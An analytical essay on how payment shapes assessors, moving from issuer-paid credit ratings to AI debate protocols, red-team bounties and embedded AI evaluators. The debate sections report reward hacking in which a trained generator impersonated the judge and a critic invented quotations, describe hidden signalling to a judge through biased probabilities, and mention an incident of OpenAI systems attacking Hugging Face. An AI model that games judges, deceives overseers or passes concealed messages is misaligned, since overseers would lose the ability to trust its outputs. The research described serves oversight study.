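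Lawrence White (2010), in *The Credit Rating Agencies*, offers several possible reasons why rating agencies switched from charging investors to charging bond issuers. Photocopiers let investors share a rating manual that only one of them had bought. The bankruptcy of the Penn Central railroad in 1970 alarmed bond buyers, so issuers became more willing to pay for reassurance. Regulators had also restricted banks and other institutions to bonds with good enough ratings, so issuers needed a rating to sell to them. White does not think any of these reasons fully explains why the change came when it did.

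S&P began charging bond issuers four years after Moody's did. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in the 1970s. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower. After S&P also began to charge them, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

A general improvement in the economy cannot easily explain the result, because Moody's was rating the same bonds. S&P's ratings rose only where the conflict of interest was greater, among bonds that promised higher fees or had lower credit quality. Another possible explanation is that issuers who paid were more willing to share good news with S&P in private. That information could matter more for the weaker bonds, but it is harder to see why it would matter more for those with higher fees. The result is good evidence that issuer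 payment raised ratings, though it comes from a single change at one agency.

More recent comparisons have found similar results. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

### Competition and ratings shopping

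Competition among rating agencies may not make ratings more accurate, because the customer who pays for a rating wants a high one. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, studied the growth of a third agency, Fitch, in a market that Moody's and S&P had dominated. As Fitch's market share grew, Moody's and S&P's ratings rose and became worse at predicting default. They also became less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded, another sign that they carried less information.

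Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang (2015) later disputed this. They argued that Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that differed from others in ways that also affected their ratings. When they controlled for such differences, they found no link between Fitch's market share and higher ratings. Whether competition inflates corporate ratings is therefore unsettled.

Published ratings can be too high even if every agency is honest. Suppose two agencies rate a bond independently, and each is equally likely to be one notch too high or one notch too low. An issuer that sees both ratings and publishes only the better one will publish a rating that is too high three times out of four, and the average published rating will be half a notch too high. With three agencies, the average error rises to three-quarters of a notch. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp (2009) analysed this practice,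 known as ratings shopping, and showed that it does more damage when assets are complex, because the agencies' opinions then differ more.

Shopping for ratings was especially easy with mortgage securities. An agency often received its full fee only if the issuer used its rating, so the fee depended partly on the rating being favourable. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the main agencies that required issuers to pay for the initial review whether or not they used the rating. An agency then lost less money by being strict on one security, but the issuer could still take its next security to another agency.

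### Mortgage securities and the 2008 crisis

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks combined thousands of home loans and sold claims on the repayments. They divided these claims into layers. Holders of the lowest layer took the first losses, so the top layer could receive an AAA rating even if many of the borrowers were risky. A few investment banks arranged most of the deals, so a rating agency that offended one of them could lose a lot of business.

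The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* in 2011 after a two-year inquiry. The report found that credit rating agencies later downgraded to junk status more than 90 percent of the AAA ratings they had given to 2006 and 2007 securities backed by subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit. Internal messages linked some decisions to competition for business. In 2004, for example, an S&P employee told colleagues about a meeting to discuss changing the rating criteria because of the "ongoing threat of losing deals".

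The subcommittee also blamed understaffing and models that relied on too little information about the newer, riskier loans and did not allow for a severe fall in house prices. Investor-paid agencies with the same models might have made many of the same mistakes, but agencies paid by issuers had little reason to correct errors that produced high ratings. Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside a single agency. The team that monitored existing securities judged them more accurately than the team that dealt with the issuers, and the difference between their judgments predicted later downgrades. A general lack of skill at the agency cannot explain this gap.

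### The case for issuer-paid ratings

Issuer payment has advantages. The ratings are free to the public, including small investors who could not afford a subscription. Issuers also show the agencies confidential forecasts and plans that an outside analyst would not see. A US rule against sharing company information selectively took effect in 2000 but exempted rating agencies until 2010. Philippe Jorion, Zhu Liu and Charles Shi (2005) found that share prices reacted more strongly to rating changes after the rule took effect, as one would expect if the agencies knew things that other analysts no longer did.

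The ratings also still largely separated safer borrowers from riskier ones. In 2009, by S&P's own count, about 0.3 percent of companies with investment-grade ratings defaulted, compared with nearly 10 percent of those rated as junk. Even the mortgage ratings were informative. Adam Ashcraft, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham and James Vickery (2010), in *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom*, found that the agencies gave high ratings to a smaller share of a deal when its loans were riskier, but also that standards declined between early 2005 and mid-2007.

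Losses on the top-rated mortgage securities were smaller than the downgrades suggest. Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig (2018) examined mortgage securities issued up to 2008 without a government guarantee and found that those rated AAA had lost an average of 2.3 percent by the end of 2013. A downgrade to junk means that some loss has become likely, but the loss may be small. Still, 2.3 percent is a lot for securities that were supposed to carry almost no risk.

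Credit ratings can rank bonds correctly even if every rating is too high. If an agency raised all its ratings by one notch, the safest bonds would still be at the top, and investors who knew about the increase could subtract the notch. But a rule that lets a bank or insurer hold any bond above a certain grade doesn't adjust for inflated ratings, so the bank or insurer can take more risk than the regulator intended.

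### The proposal to assign raters

During the debate over the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US law on financial reform, Senator Al Franken proposed to stop issuers of complex securities from choosing their first rater. A board under the SEC would assign an agency to each new security. The board could choose at random or by a formula, and could give more work to agencies with better records. Issuers could still buy additional ratings. The Senate approved the amendment by 64 votes to 35 in May 2010.

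Like the Gujarat system, the plan stops clients from choosing who assesses them, and rewarding good records would give agencies some of the same incentive as the accuracy bonus. But pollution back-checks took days, whereas the quality of a rating may not become clear until a recession years later, so a board might have to judge agencies on weak evidence. Agencies sure of a share of the work could also become careless, and investors might take an assignment as a government endorsement.

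House and Senate negotiators turned the amendment into a requirement that the SEC conduct a study and then set up an assignment system unless it found a better alternative. The SEC published the study in December 2012 and held a public discussion in 2013, but did not create the board. The plan was therefore never tested to see whether assigned raters would have been more accurate.

### Private credit ratings

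The dispute returned in 2025 over private credit, the loans that investment funds and other lenders make directly to companies instead of through public bond markets. US life insurers hold large amounts of this debt. Many of its ratings are private letters that only the borrower and selected investors see, so outsiders cannot compare them with later defaults. Smaller agencies issue many of these ratings.

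Staff at the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which coordinates US state insurance regulators, compared a sample of private ratings with their own assessments and found the private ratings an average of 2.74 notches higher. The association later withdrew the report. The gap is consistent with ratings shopping or leniency, but the staff could also have been too cautious, and it will take years of repayments to find out. In autumn 2025 the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, warned that commercial incentives could lead smaller agencies to inflate ratings. Colm Kelleher, the chairman of the bank UBS, compared the insurers' search for favourable ratings to what happened before 2008.

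Returning to investor-paid ratings would not necessarily solve this problem. US insurers must hold more capital against investments with low ratings, so an insurer may want a high grade as much as the borrower does. An agency paid by the insurer would then face much the same pressure. In the 1970s, by contrast, many of S&P's subscribers just wanted to avoid bonds that would default. The pressure to give high ratings depends on whether the person who chooses the rater loses money when the rating is wrong.

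The insurance regulators have moved towards checking the raters instead of replacing them. Under a procedure due to take effect in January 2026, the association's staff can challenge a rating that differs from their own assessment by at least three notches. If the challenge succeeds, the insurer can no longer use that rating to calculate how much capital it needs. As in Gujarat, this adds a second opinion, but the insurer and the borrower still choose who gives the first, paid one.

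## Does AI debate reward anyone for keeping a dispute alive?

The original design for AI debate rewards the debating systems for winning and gives them nothing for length. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe the method as a game in five steps:

1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer, and the answers may agree.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
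4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
5. One system's gain is the other's loss, and training makes each more likely to win.

In the paper's example, a user asks where to go on holiday, and one system answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the user's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has no reply that could change the judge's mind. It can be short even when the full list of points about Alaska and Bali is very long, because it follows a single line of argument.

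AI debate relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, training systems to win debates should produce systems that tell the truth from the start. After training, a system can answer questions directly, so its users don't have to wait for a debate.

### Rewards for debaters and judges

The verdict determines a debater's reward, so an extra round benefits the debater only if it changes the verdict. In the 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues, a debater's score was the logarithm of the probability the judge finally assigned to the debater's side. They deliberately set no penalty for length. With one, a debater who expected to lose could have reduced that penalty by arguing badly and losing sooner.

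Human judges are expensive, so Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict human verdicts and using it to decide most debates. Training rewards the model for matching the human verdict, regardless of the debate's length. But an AI judge can still favor longer arguments. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a tournament with arguments of about 100, 200 and 300 words, and the longer arguments persuaded the AI judge more. Under such a judge, rewarding debaters for winning encourages longer statements, though not more rounds if the designer has fixed their number.

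Human judges are more likely to have a financial interest in long debates. The judges in the 2023 experiment, all New York University employees, were paid by the hour, which favoured long debates, but their score fell slightly with each extra round. If a judge gave the right answer a probability of 80 percent, for example, another round would improve their score only if it raised that probability to about 83 percent.

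Debates between humans lasted 2.7 rounds on average, and sessions with a single human adviser lasted 4.0. The wage was the same in both, so it cannot explain the difference. Judges who heard a single adviser averaged −1.24 points, while a judge who declared even odds at the start and stopped would have scored −1. The extra rounds lowered their scores by at most about 0.2 points on average, so length alone does not explain the poor result. The scoring rule also penalized overconfidence heavily.

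For the 2024 experiment, Khan and colleagues recruited 30 human judges through Pareto, an annotation platform, and kept 21 after a test. The work took more than a thousand hours. Every debate had three rounds, so a judge could not earn more by asking for another. Judges could still have earned more by reading slowly if they were paid by the hour, or by skimming if they were paid per debate. Both experiments are now dated, since their AI debaters were mostly versions of GPT-4 and the strongest debaters in the 2023 experiment were human.

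A firm that supplies judges by the hour would likewise earn more from long debates, while one that charges per verdict would earn more from many quick ones. But if the developer fixes the number of rounds, the firm doesn't control when a debate ends and so can't profit by stalling. No known study has compared debate judges paid by the round with judges paid another way, so it is unknown whether paying by the round would lengthen debates or distort verdicts.

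### When confusion pays

A debater with the weaker case can benefit from an undecided judge even though it gets no reward for a longer debate. Suppose it wins 10 percent of the time when the judge understands the arguments and 50 percent when the judge cannot tell who is right. Trying to confuse the judge then improves its chance of winning if the attempt works more than one time in five, even if a failed attempt means certain defeat.

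The same confusion lowers the opponent's chance from 90 to 50 percent, so the opponent has an equally strong reason to make things clear. The outcome depends on whether confusing a judge is easier than undoing the confusion.

Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can justify it, because some questions are too hard for a short debate. A losing debater could misuse this rule. In a 100-move debate about who wins a board game, for example, a losing side that can delay defeat beyond 100 moves can claim that the game will take too long to settle. To test this, the two sides play, one trying to win quickly and the other to hold out. If the side trying to win quickly does so within 100 moves, the claim was false.

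The test works for a game with clear rules, but a claim that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare is harder to refute. Debate would be useless if such claims always won. Developers would notice if the systems constantly claimed ignorance, but they might not notice when a system failed to admit ignorance and should have.

A training experiment at Google DeepMind has since shown how a reward can favour raising doubts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to solve mathematics problems, as the generator, and to argue that the solutions were wrong, as the critic. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times, and each role's reward was the share of the eight votes it won.

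The critic learned to point out steps the generator had skipped, but also to quibble about the wording of problems, such as whether numbers should be real or complex. These quibbles rarely won a majority but sometimes won a vote or two. One vote in eight earned the critic a reward of 0.125, while conceding that a solution was correct would normally earn nothing. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. Rewarding a checker that seldom encounters a real error is a wider problem, and this reward made it worse by giving credit for partial doubt.

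Allowing the judge to declare a draw did not help. In preliminary tests, debates with draws did no better than training without a critic.

### Obfuscated arguments

Confusion is hardest to undo when neither debater can find the flaw in an argument. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after experiments where people debated counterintuitive physics questions. Dishonest debaters built long arguments from many small steps, and their opponents knew the conclusion was false but could not tell which step was wrong.

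Barnes also gave a mathematical example. No known method can efficiently factor the product of two very large prime numbers, but a quick test can show that the product is not prime. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges and asserts that no range contains a factor. The opponent knows that this is false but has to choose a range to challenge. If only one of the ten contains a factor, a guess has a one in ten chance of being right. The dishonest debater then divides the chosen range into ten more. After five divisions, the opponent has only a one in 100,000 chance of having found the error.

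The judge sees an argument that survives almost every challenge. Sound but complicated arguments look the same, so the judge cannot simply reject everything complicated. Michael and colleagues did not find this to be a significant problem in their own debates, where both sides could quote from a short story. A piece of evidence could settle their questions more easily than it could settle a claim about an enormous number.

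### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's task. One system, the prover, defends an answer by dividing it into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each claim is true, rather than find the false one. The prover then chooses one claim to examine further and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this until they reach a claim small enough for a human to judge.

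In each round the prover earns

direction × (new value − old probability) × weight

The direction is +1 if the prover said the old probability was too low, −1 if too high, and 0 if about right. To find the new value, the protocol draws random answers to the smaller claims from the estimator's probabilities and works out whether those answers would make the larger claim true (1) or false (0). In the last round, the new value comes from human judgment. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

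Suppose the estimator gives a claim a 30 percent chance of being true, then gives the claim's parts probabilities that imply 80 percent. A prover who said the first figure was too low earns an average of 0.5 times that round's weight. The weights rise from round to round, so exposing the estimator's inconsistency in a late round outweighs earlier losses. The prover also receives a small opening reward, which is larger on average when the estimator agrees with the prover's answer.

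In the example with prime numbers, the estimator can say that the number is not prime and give each of the ten ranges a 10 percent chance of containing the factor. The prover will probably choose a range that doesn't contain it, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. After the next division it is off by about 0.01. The prover cannot show that any particular estimate is unreasonable, and it receives almost no reward. It therefore no longer benefits from hiding a flaw that neither side can find.

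Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average reward low using only moderately more computation than the prover. But the estimator's computation grows exponentially with the number of claims in each division, so that number has to stay small.

The guarantee for an honest prover needs stronger assumptions. The prover must know the answer to every smaller claim it raises, and its argument must be stable, meaning that small errors in the parts cause only small errors in the whole. A number ρ measures this stability. If each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong.

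A conclusion that needs support from only a majority of studies, and has it from two-thirds, has a ρ of 4. A proof with ten steps that must all be right has a ρ of 10. If each part has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, the first conclusion is wrong at most 8 percent of the time and the second up to 20 percent. The protocol rejects a correct answer when every available argument for it is fragile, so doubt still helps one side, now the estimator.

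The guarantees also hold on average over many questions, not for every debate. They depend on training that finds the best strategies and on sound human judgment at the end. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem by changing the definition of stability. The protocol is a theoretical answer to obfuscated arguments, and experiments are needed to test whether language models can learn to follow it.

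### How much a judge must read

A long debate need not take much of the judge's time. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how many bits, or single yes-or-no symbols, a judge has to inspect. Suppose one debater does a calculation with about a million elementary steps and writes down the result of each, and the other points to a wrong step. The judge reads about 20 bits to learn which step it is and 3 more to check its two inputs and its output. For a calculation with a billion steps, the judge would read about 33 bits in total.

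A similar shortcut provably exists for every problem that a debate of manageable length can settle. The amount of reading grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, and choosing what to read at random would not reduce it much.

The result concerns how much the judge reads, not the length of the transcript, which has a million entries in this example. A supplier who charged for every token of the debate would earn a thousand times as much from the larger calculation, while a judge who charged for each bit inspected would earn less than 50% more.

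The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Such a debater could factor any number and would never face an obfuscated argument, so the result does not cover the problem that prover-estimator debate addresses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list tests with real language models among the open problems.

### When another round helps

The experiment by Kenton and colleagues provides evidence on extra rounds. They first trained the generator without a critic, rewarding it for convincing the judge. It learned to deceive the judge instead of solving more problems, for example by inserting comments that impersonated the judge. When training was 30 percent complete, about 90 percent of its answers did this. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level. Accuracy reached 77.3 percent with training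 on the correct answers, which developers would not have for the questions that matter most.

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its responses to under fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. The weakened judge did better with a critique than without one, and better still when the generator could reply. With the reply, training reached nearly the same accuracy as with the normal judge and a single critique. In preliminary tests, the normal judge had gained nothing from the reply.

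More rounds are therefore not necessarily a sign of stalling, since a weak judge may need a reply that a stronger one doesn't. With the weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and a reply gave the generator a chance to expose this. But the replies also contained accusations and words in capital letters, so some of the benefit may have come from one side's tricks cancelling out the other's.

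Other experiments suggest that the benefit soon ends. When Khan and colleagues extended debates to as many as six rounds, a weaker AI judge became less accurate after the second round, while a stronger one stayed about as accurate. This is consistent with the DeepMind result, because the longest debate there had only three statements, while two rounds in Khan and colleagues' experiments contained four.

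Elasky and colleagues did not train their debaters and found no measurable benefit from rebuttals. They found that the critique helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. If the judge neither checks the claims nor solves the problem, another exchange between the same two systems is unlikely to help.

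Long statements cause a separate problem. Without a word limit, DeepMind's critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but Kenton and colleagues note that such limits also leave less room to explain a subtle error. A developer could therefore have good reason to allow another round while keeping each statement short.

A debater with a hidden aim could also benefit from more rounds. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a protocol in which a debater has to report many probabilities accurately, but small errors do not affect who wins. By reporting each probability slightly too high or too low, the debater can pass the judge information about something unrelated to the question. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. If each round conveyed 0.01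 bits, a hundred rounds could convey about one bit, enough to answer a yes-or-no question.

The verdict can still be correct, so checking verdicts would not reveal the practice. Holland and colleagues propose that the opposing debater also look for errors that persist in one direction over several rounds, which would require some extra work from the judge. They show that the opportunity exists in a mathematical model. The length of the calculation sets the number of rounds in that protocol, so a debater with a hidden aim could exploit a long debate but not extend one.

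### Paying for changes of belief

A debate designer may want to reward useful arguments as they appear instead of waiting for the verdict. One way is to reward changes in the judge's belief, but rewarding total movement instead of net movement also rewards a debater for making the judge swing back and forth. Suppose the judge's probability for an answer rises from 0.5 to 0.8, falls back to 0.5 and rises to 0.8 again. A reward for total movement adds the sizes of all three changes and comes to 0.9. A reward for net movement counts the fall as negative and comes to 0.3, the same as for a single rise from 0.5 to 0.8.

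Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020), as Michael and colleagues describe it, rewards one system for producing the arguments that change a judge model's belief the most. On this description, the reward is closer to total than to net movement and could encourage swings. But the judge model is trained to predict what a human would believe after hearing every possible argument, which works against swings. An argument would not move a judge model that predicted perfectly to 0.8 if the model could foresee the rebuttal.

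Even with a perfect judge model, a reward for total movement in belief would favour releasing information in instalments. If one argument settles the question, belief moves from 0.5 to 0 or 1, a movement of 0.5. If the system first gives a hint that moves belief to 0.25 or 0.75 and then settles the question, the hint adds 0.25 and the final step adds an average of 0.375. The average total is 0.625 for the same information.

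Net movement removes both incentives, but it pays for persuasion whether the answer is right or wrong. A market scoring rule, which economists designed for prediction markets, pays for net movement towards the truth. Each participant can change a shared forecast. When the correct answer is known, the participant receives

log₂(new probability of the correct answer) − log₂(old probability of the correct answer)

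The table applies the three rewards to the same swings.

| Reward | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.8 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.8 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total movement | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Net movement | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Market scoring rule, answer is right | 0.68 | −0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Market scoring rule, answer is wrong | −1.32 | 1.32 | −1.32 | −1.32 |

A participant who thinks the answer is 80 percent likely to be right expects to earn 0.28 by moving the forecast from 0.5 to 0.8. One who thinks it is 50 percent likely expects to lose 0.32 by making the same move, so bluffing costs money. The debaters' score in the 2023 experiment offered only part of this protection. It depended only on the judge's final belief, so debaters earned nothing from swings along the way, but a debater with the wrong answer still scored better by persuading the judge of it.

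Market scoring rules require a correct answer or a later judgment that everyone trusts, and developers use debate largely because they have neither. A developer could apply such a rule to a sample of questions that experts later settle at greater expense. But the rule would still give an argument the same reward in the tenth round as in the first. A debater would therefore lose nothing by holding the argument back, unless the reward shrank with each round or a rival might use the argument first.

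## What do red-team contractors and evaluation vendors gain from open questions?

Red-teamers, unlike the systems in an AI debate, earn money, and how they are paid affects what they report. In 2023 OpenAI set up a network of outside experts to test its models. It promised to pay them for each project they joined and said that a member might work as little as five to ten hours a year. An hourly rate would reward slow work, but members had little chance to stall because OpenAI chose the projects and decided when they ended. A red-teaming firm has more opportunity to stall if it tells its client how many days a test needs.

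Some firms work on a retainer, a regular fee for being available. They gain nothing by stretching a test or adding doubtful findings, but they want the client to renew. Brundage and colleagues reported that outside assessments of AI usually take place under confidential contracts, so few retainers are public.

Developers publish the terms of their bounties. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who found a universal jailbreak for its biology safeguards, meaning a single method that got past them on all ten test questions. It offered $10,000 to the first team that got past them on all ten using several methods. Because a rival may claim the prize first, testers have no reason to delay reporting a jailbreak, but they do have a reason to keep partial results to themselves.

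A bounty also pays nothing for the discovery that a safeguard works. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes a programme at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, that offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours and found none. Anthropic would have had to pay for all those hours under an hourly contract. In a public challenge in February 2025, participants spent about 3,700 hours and Anthropic paid four winners a total of $55,000. That is about $15 per hour worked, but the other participants received nothing.

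| Contract | Pay if the tester finds nothing | Main temptation |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly fee | Full | Prolonging |
| Retainer | Full | Leniency before renewal |
| Bounty for each flaw | None | Over-finding, or splitting one flaw into several reports |
| Prize for the first success | None | Hiding partial results |

### The cost of weak reports

Suppose a valid report earns $500, and a tester can use an AI tool to produce a plausible report for $5 in time and fees. Sending it is profitable on average if it has more than a 1 percent chance of being valid. If 2 percent of reports are valid and the recipient spends $100 of staff time checking each one, the tester gains an average of $5 per report, while the recipient spends $5,000 on checking for every real flaw. Before AI tools, a convincing false report could take hours to write, so many were not worth sending. Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags (2016),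 in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*, attribute part of the large number of invalid reports to this mismatch between the interests of testers and recipients.

Duplicate reports add to the recipient's work even though the flaws they describe are real. Most programmes pay only the first person to report a flaw. If ten testers run the same tool on the same code, nine may earn nothing, and the recipient still has to read ten reports. A tester who fears being second also has a reason to submit a finding before checking it.

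The best-known case is curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about a fifth of that year's security reports looked like worthless AI output, and that only about 5 percent of all reports had identified a real vulnerability. Each report occupied three or four members of the security team for half an hour, sometimes much longer, and some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

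Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) reports that the programme had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019. More than 15 percent of reports were once valid, but the rate fell below 5 percent in 2025. If three people each spend half an hour on every report, that drop raises the time spent per valid report from 10 hours to 30. The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that technology companies support, funded the bounties, so the curl team's main burden was sorting the reports.

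The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, though it still accepts them. Stenberg said he wanted to remove the incentive to send in poorly researched reports, whether a person or an AI had written them. By April he said he was getting less rubbish, but so many good reports that they took him hours a day.

This is what one would expect if the money had attracted the weak reports. But AI tools were improving during the same months, and the project also changed the platform where it received reports, so ending the bounty may not explain all of the improvement. AI tools were not the whole problem either. In September 2025, while the bounty was still open, the researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a list of possible faults he had found with AI tools, which led to about 50 fixes.

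Sorting can be cheaper when a machine does it. In a 2025 competition on Gray Swan's platform, about 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, and more than 60,000 of those attempts succeeded. The prizes totalled $171,800, less than $3 per success. No human team could have read every attempt, so such a competition depends on automated judges. A tester may earn money by fooling the judge instead. People may also disagree about whether a model's answer is harmful, whereas a curl developer can test a reported flaw by running the code.

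### The evaluation market in late 2026

Evaluation vendors usually sell an assessment rather than individual findings. Until recently, most tested a finished model shortly before its release. This changed after a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Anthropic then said it would bring in outside evaluators, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access" to his company's systems. Evaluators who work inside a developer in this way are called embedded evaluators.

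On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations for a trial. Apollo Research has sent a team of six for four months to examine whether models covertly work against their developers. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its outputs. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, and relays a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

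The vendors differ in how they get their money. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that neither Transluce nor its staff will take payment for the six-week pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic funding for such work unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that the leading developers pay into a common fund.

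A vendor that takes no fee still depends on the developer for access. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and it decides whether to grant requests for more access. It can also ask Transluce to remove confidential information from the report, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In return, Transluce keeps editorial control and may disclose which requests OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report.

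Several researchers say these terms fall short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had recently fired from its safety staff, contrasted employee-level access with "being hired to do a specific job". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

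### Rehiring and access

A vendor that wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, though they have not settled the details of that access. METR has a preliminary agreement for another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. This winter's reports may therefore influence what Transluce and METR get to see next year. Researchers who want to study unreleased models may value that access more than a fee.

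The developer can also influence a report through the publication process. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. Publishing an unfixed weakness could help attackers, but the delay also means that readers learn of the problem only once the company can announce a remedy.

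No known study has measured whether AI evaluators soften their conclusions. The argument that evaluators are lenient rests on their incentives, warnings from Brundage and colleagues, and the record of credit ratings and the Gujarat audits.

Some recent events suggest the opposite. In November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's IPO, METR published an assessment of how far the company was using AI to speed up its own model development. NPR reports that the assessment prompted concern about how close the leading companies were to AI that builds more powerful AI by itself. On December 4, less than three weeks after the four-month pilot was announced, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed it.

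An evaluator that cared most about winning its next contract would probably have kept quiet in both cases. But these are only two examples, and outsiders cannot see the findings that an evaluator left out or softened. Complaining about access is also less risky for a vendor than it seems, because the complaint protects its reputation if the vendor later turns out to have missed something.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's freedom to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so, and readers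 can then learn that evidence is missing, though they still cannot see it.

### The market for further tests

Vendors also want a lasting market, so they have an incentive to produce new tests and findings that call for more testing. An evaluator that settles a question has to find another one to test. It could avoid this by reporting that the results are worrying but inconclusive, or by inventing a category of risk that only a new test can measure.

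An inconclusive report can both please a vendor's client and bring the vendor more work. Suppose each repeat assessment is worth 100 to a vendor, and a developer invites the vendor back nine times in ten after a reassuring report but only five times in ten after a damaging one. An inconclusive report also brings an invitation nine times in ten, and half the time it leads to a follow-up study worth another 100. The expected value is 90 for a reassuring report, 50 for a damaging one and 140 for an inconclusive one. These numbers are invented, and a vendor that never reached a conclusion would eventually lose its clients.

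Evaluators sometimes publicly call for more of their own services. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), for example, argues for evaluators with the same access as employees and mentions the steps Apollo has taken towards becoming one. But the argument does not depend on Apollo's commercial interests. The Hugging Face incident arose early in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it. Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, which no test of the model alone can reveal, and that models may recognise when someone is testing them.

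Commercial assurance firms have a similar interest. Avani Desai, who runs the AI assurance company Schellman, welcomes a new quarterly service in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026). It combines a standard examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents. A firm that retests four times a year can charge for four rounds instead of one. AI agents change quickly, though, so last spring's result may be a poor guide to the current product.

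There is no known case of a vendor shaping a finding to win further work, so the idea that evaluators create questions to sustain demand for their services rests on argument alone. Many questions also stay open for good reasons. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes how hard it remains to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. A useful study would check whether evaluators who can sell follow-up work recommend it more often than those who cannot, when assessing similar models.

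Developers can also keep a question open by limiting evaluators' access. EconoTimes reported that, according to researchers at Nightingale, the limits on Apollo's access could prevent it from reaching a definitive finding. An inconclusive result would spare OpenAI a damaging verdict while allowing it to say that outsiders had examined its models. It would then be a mistake to blame Apollo, since OpenAI had controlled the evidence.

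### The AEF-1 standard

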